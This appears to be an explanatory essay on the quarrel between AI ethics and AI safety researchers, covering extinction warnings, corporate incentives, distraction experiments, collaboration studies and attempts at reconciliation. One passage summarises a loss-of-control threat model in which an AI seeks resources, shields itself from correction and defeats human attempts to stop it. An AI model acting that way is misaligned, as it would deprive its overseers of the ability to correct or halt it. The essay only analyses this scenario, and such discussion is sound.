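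Bender has kept to the older position. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) records that she described companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article in spring 2026. When David Krueger, one of Sanders's panellists, said that the danger came from agents designed to act on their own, Bender replied on the podcast that these were text-producing machines connected to other software so that they take "random actions". Agents can make serious mistakes, but random actions would not have produced the Riemann proof, and her description would give a listener a poor idea of what agents can do.

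None of this shows that the warnings of extinction are right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of warning. The first is about accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen, and does not require a machine smarter than people. The second is about loss of control. For that to happen, developers would have to fail to specify what they want, and the system would have to seek resources, protect itself from correction, become far more capable than people, and defeat their attempts to stop it. The Riemann proof makes great capability more plausible, but it is very little evidence about whether a system would resist correction.

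Tegmark's argument on Sanders's panel skipped most of those steps. He invited the audience to visit a zoo and notice that the smartest species was not in the cages. Hanna objected that intelligence does not by itself determine who dominates whom, which is a good reply. Bender added that viruses and bacteria can kill us too. But her example also supports Tegmark's side, because it shows that something can be extremely dangerous without having a mind like ours.

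People can also support a pause without believing the inflated description. Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter, although he doubts that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence.

### Whether the companies benefit

Companies appear to gain from talk of danger. In the summer of 2023 their executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on AI risk, which Hanna and Bender call "toothless". In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had increased so much. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses this announcement to argue that executives' warnings help keep regulators away and give large companies more control over the technology. Quanta Magazine suggests that frightening stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". According to the BBC's *Why AI companies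 want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders answer that they are only warning about an inevitable future. A company that withholds a model loses sales but gains publicity, and the announcement alone cannot show which effect is larger.

There is little evidence that the warnings themselves bring in money. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, but their explanation is reasonable and the critics have not ruled it out.

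Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to be worth a lot of money, whereas causing cancer does not help cigarettes sell.

Many safety advocates demand things that would seriously harm the companies' business. The pause letter asked them to stop their most important work. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed that call. The extinction statement made no specific demands, so Altman and Hassabis could sign it without changing what their companies did. The charge of serving the companies therefore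 fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter.

Companies have been less welcoming of binding rules. *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) cites a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on "Big Tech's covert defanging" of the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 whistleblowers told the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. These events fit a modest version of the critics' claim, that companies welcome vague warnings about the future but dislike laws that would make them act on those warnings.

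Gebru's version is harder to test. She told Duran that the companies were amplifying the danger before selling shares, then added that they were using it as an excuse not to sell them. If the warnings help a company whether or not it sells shares, neither choice could count as evidence against her theory. She also recalled Musk telling her in 2015 that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human being. Musk may have been wrong, but he said this long before the share sales she was discussing.

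Even proof that a warning benefits AI companies would not show that the warning is false. Smoke alarm makers profit from people's fear of fire, but fires do kill people. An AI company's interest in a warning is a reason to ask for evidence beyond its word, such as the full record of a test or an outside check. The same caution applies to reassurances. Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at Meta, dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative and said current problems deserved full attention. Meta had an interest in that message too, but this does not make Clegg wrong or discredit the ethics researchers who agree with him.

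### Whether the warnings distract

In a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They urged people to discuss actual risks instead. Their claim that these narratives distract people from actual risks is partly about psychology, and researchers can test that part.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated the dangers of AI.

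The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. The main exception was in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

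These are good experiments on the effect of reading a few headlines once. But participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, whereas a legislature has limited hearing time and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

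Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis of attention outside the laboratory, written by someone who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety camp. Searches for many ethics researchers and organizations held steady or rose after that spring's extinction warnings, and several well-known ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical model linked interest in existential risk to fewer searches about copyright but more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. For most topics, the model showed no clear effect. The author called this evidence weak because other events could have affected the searches.

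Funding had not collapsed either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million and Gebru's institute $1.1 million. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and the analysis ended that year. The analysis also could not show how much money the ethics groups would have received without the talk of extinction.

The policy record is mixed on whether attention to existential risk crowds out present harms. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, which the 2023 analysis accepted as some evidence of crowding out. On their podcast, Bender and Hanna complained that one of the US Senate's nine AI forums was devoted entirely to existential risk. In California,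 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024, the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

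## Attempts to reconcile the two camps

How capable AI is and how dangerous it is are separate questions, and serious people hold every combination of answers. Yet people often assume that only those impressed by AI's abilities think it is dangerous.

### Four positions on capability and danger

Bender doubts the abilities of AI systems but still fears the harm they can do. TIME calls her a "machine-learning myth buster" and describes her research on the dangers of language models. In a February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) argued that developing and selling AI dehumanizes people, for example through "ghost work", the hidden human labour behind automated systems. She urged scholars to speak up about exploitative labour practices and environmental damage.

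Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen have high hopes for AI and little fear of it. Häggström writes that they most fear excessive caution, which could slow or stop the progress AI would bring.

Two rival forecasts from April 2025 take other positions. The scenario *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence will probably arrive within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. The two teams compared their views that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

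| | Sees grave danger | Thinks the danger is manageable or exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects extremely capable AI soon** | The *AI 2027* authors, in Asterisk, expect other controls to fail against superhuman AI unless developers solve alignment (getting AI to act on human values). | Andreessen and other accelerationists, according to Häggström, see overregulation as the greater threat. |
| **Doubts it** | Bender denies that "AI" names any coherent technology, existing or near, but warns of harm to workers and the environment. | Narayanan and Kapoor, in Asterisk, expect slow change and think controls other than alignment will help to manage it. |

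Bender and *AI 2027* describe different dangers. Bender fears what companies and governments do with systems that work badly, while *AI 2027* warns of systems so capable that no one can stop them. These concerns would probably lead to different laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also take the risks seriously. They think AI will matter at least as much as the internet and should not control critical systems.

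*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that even four categories are too few. It calls the two-camp picture a "false binary", because people also disagree about whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether openly released models are a serious risk, and how much anyone can control where technology goes. Their answers don't divide neatly between ethics and safety.

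Bristow and colleagues still think the camps differ in important ways. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, whereas ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Their values differ too. Safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize those who carry the heaviest burdens. The subject was so sensitive that Bristow and colleagues withheld seven of their references and did not name the people who commented on the essay.

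### How seldom the two fields discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted their collection of 3,555 papers by how each one dealt with the tension between the fields. They defined four modes of engagement:

- radical confrontation, an active effort to discredit the other side;
- disengagement, a refusal to deal with the substance of the other side's views;
- compartmentalized coexistence, in which each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only rhetorically;
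- critical bridging, which sets out the disagreements openly while looking for common ground and joint work.

Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The other 163 were divided among coexistence (72), bridging (59) and confrontation (32). Nineteen papers were excluded because their full text was not online.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, or how directly it discussed the other field's positions, and on integration, or how far it brought the two fields' ideas into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. Bridging papers scored high on both scales, and disengaged papers scored low on both. Papers classed as confrontation scored high only on engagement, and those classed as coexistence scored high only on integration.

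These cut-offs are cruder than the definitions. A paper on fair hiring software that never mentions extinction counts as disengaged, although omitting a topic is not the same as refusing to discuss it. A courteous critique of the other field can count as radical confrontation if it does not also combine the two fields' ideas. So the 95.4% figure mostly shows that researchers write about their own subjects.

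Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the scores by reading 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but because the model's reasons had influenced their scores, the final figures don't show whether people would independently give the same scores.

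Confrontational papers made up 1.48% of the ethics papers (26) and 0.34% of the safety papers (6). This difference does not show that ethics researchers are more hostile, because the collection consists of formal papers and leaves out most of what people write on social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the quarrel takes place. A safety researcher who mocks ethics work only in online posts would not add to the safety count. The ethics papers also come from two conferences that welcome social criticism, which gives ethics researchers more occasion to criticize another field in print.

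Häggström has a similar impression from his own reading. He expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all the calls for silence he found came from the ethics side. He was looking for demands to stop talking, though, and people can express contempt in other ways. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think caricatures, such as that of ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers", persist partly because the two fields don't talk to each other. Safety researchers are likewise caricatured as all being committed to strong longtermism.

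### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration rather than argument. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together.

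By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also found that only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could reach each other in at most five steps from co-author to co-author. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" over the same network, the share rose to 21.5%, which suggests that the separation is real but moderate.

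Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. When the field labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. The divide therefore explains little of this concentration, which comes mostly from the way researchers collaborate in general, with a few prolific authors connecting everyone. Keywords from both lists appeared in the papers of 51% of the authors in the network, so many researchers evidently touch on both subjects without working with people from the other field.

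Practical proposals for reconciling the two camps include conferences with joint tracks, mixed review panels, and doctoral workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. Another proposal is for the fields to borrow each other's methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's inner workings could help auditors find bias, and ethics researchers' experience of involving the public in design could help decide which values a system should follow.

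### Working on the same research problems

The most promising shared problem is whether tests of AI measure what people think they measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model look for themes in the 163 papers outside the disengagement category, and the need for better evidence behind safety claims came up in about three quarters of the papers from each field. One ethics paper criticizes many benchmarks for not defining what they are supposed to measure. A safety paper warns that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may detect only the word "not".

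A joint standard for such tests would help with both accusations, because a bad test can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. The standard could include Bowman's rule for reporting failures. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims wherever possible, and experiments have already narrowed the dispute over distraction.

But even with better tests, people would have to decide what matters most. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark on which a model must both resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safeguards) and treat different groups fairly. These aims may conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic text have made models more biased against marginalized groups. Someone would have to choose how much of one aim to give up for the other.

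The two camps also appear to have done little joint technical work so far. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Researchers who engage with both camps mostly write about values and governance.

### Opposing the same companies

The two camps could form a political alliance without sharing a research programme. The argument for an alliance is that a few AI companies impose risks on everyone else without consent, and that this is dangerous whether the companies' systems are weak or highly capable. The camps could then campaign together for stronger competition law, legal liability for harmful outputs and limits on research into more powerful models, without first agreeing on what the models can do.

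However, this argument still depends partly on how capable AI will become. If AI will never become much more powerful, the possible harm is smaller and the benefits may outweigh it. A ban on further research would then be hard to defend, and a narrow rule, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, might be enough. Allies may also stop saying things that embarrass each other, which is a serious problem when the dispute is about evidence. Supporters can answer that the camps need to cooperate only on particular campaigns, but that would still leave out many safety researchers who work for the companies.

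Häggström argues that the two camps should oppose the accelerationists rather than each other, because ethics and safety researchers both want developers to be careful. He reports Torres's objection that safety advocates and accelerationists share ideological roots and will join forces once the safety advocates believe they have solved alignment. Häggström concedes that this objection has some support, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction risk from AI and kept racing to develop the technology.

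He also suggests that safety advocates talk less about distant generations and more about the danger to people alive now. The advice is sensible, but in the same essay he speculates that ethics researchers dismiss the risk of extinction partly because of their politics, and that speculation is unlikely to win them over. Bristow and colleagues report a more modest request from some people in ethics, who want safety advocates to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies even if the risk is real.

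### Joint institutions and statements

The main institution the two camps share is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, a committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell began planning it in May 2024, and it became a non-profit that November. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the University of Toronto institute SRI, records that the association held its first conference in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* lists both Geoffrey Hinton and Margaret Mitchell among the prominent participants. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate.

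Ethics critics have reason to ask how neutral the association is. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1.85 million for the association's general support, and a 2026 notice from the institute lists another $1.95 million. The institute was also behind the pause letter, and Bender had demanded to know who funded it. An association meant to win both sides' trust would be better off with a wider range of donors, even though the money does not prove that the institute controls the programme. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at the association's second conference, add that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

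The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors wrote a joint statement that grew out of a July 2025 workshop, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The authors agreed on eleven points. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they think it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI very rapidly in secret.

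Both groups accept that AI would stop being a normal technology if systems that could do virtually everything people can do arrived within a decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had already explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already makes that forecast look much too cautious, though it does not strictly refute it, because Claude worked with a mathematician. No author of the parrots paper took part in the statement, so it reconciles two groups of forecasters rather than the two camps.

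### The case against reconciliation

Bender denies that there is anything to reconcile. In a July 2023 essay that OODA Loop reprinted in part, she called talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical. She described one group as making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and the other as dealing with actual harms. If she is right, a compromise would give half the attention to something unreal. Häggström argues similarly from the other side that if the risk of extinction is real, pressing people to stop discussing it is a serious mistake. A compromise would not settle whether the risk is real.

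Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, but they say confrontation can also be useful because it can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative and how money shapes a debate. They accept that bridging could weaken AI governance in some cases, and warn against turning real differences of value into a "false consensus".

The two camps disagree about whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Safety researchers worry that criminals could misuse a powerful model once anyone can download it. Ethics researchers worry more about a few companies deciding who may use the technology and at what price. Both sides could sign a statement in favour of "responsible openness", but a regulator must eventually decide whether a company may release a particular model. Better evidence about misuse would help with that decision, but it would not settle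 how much risk people should accept to keep power out of a few companies' hands.
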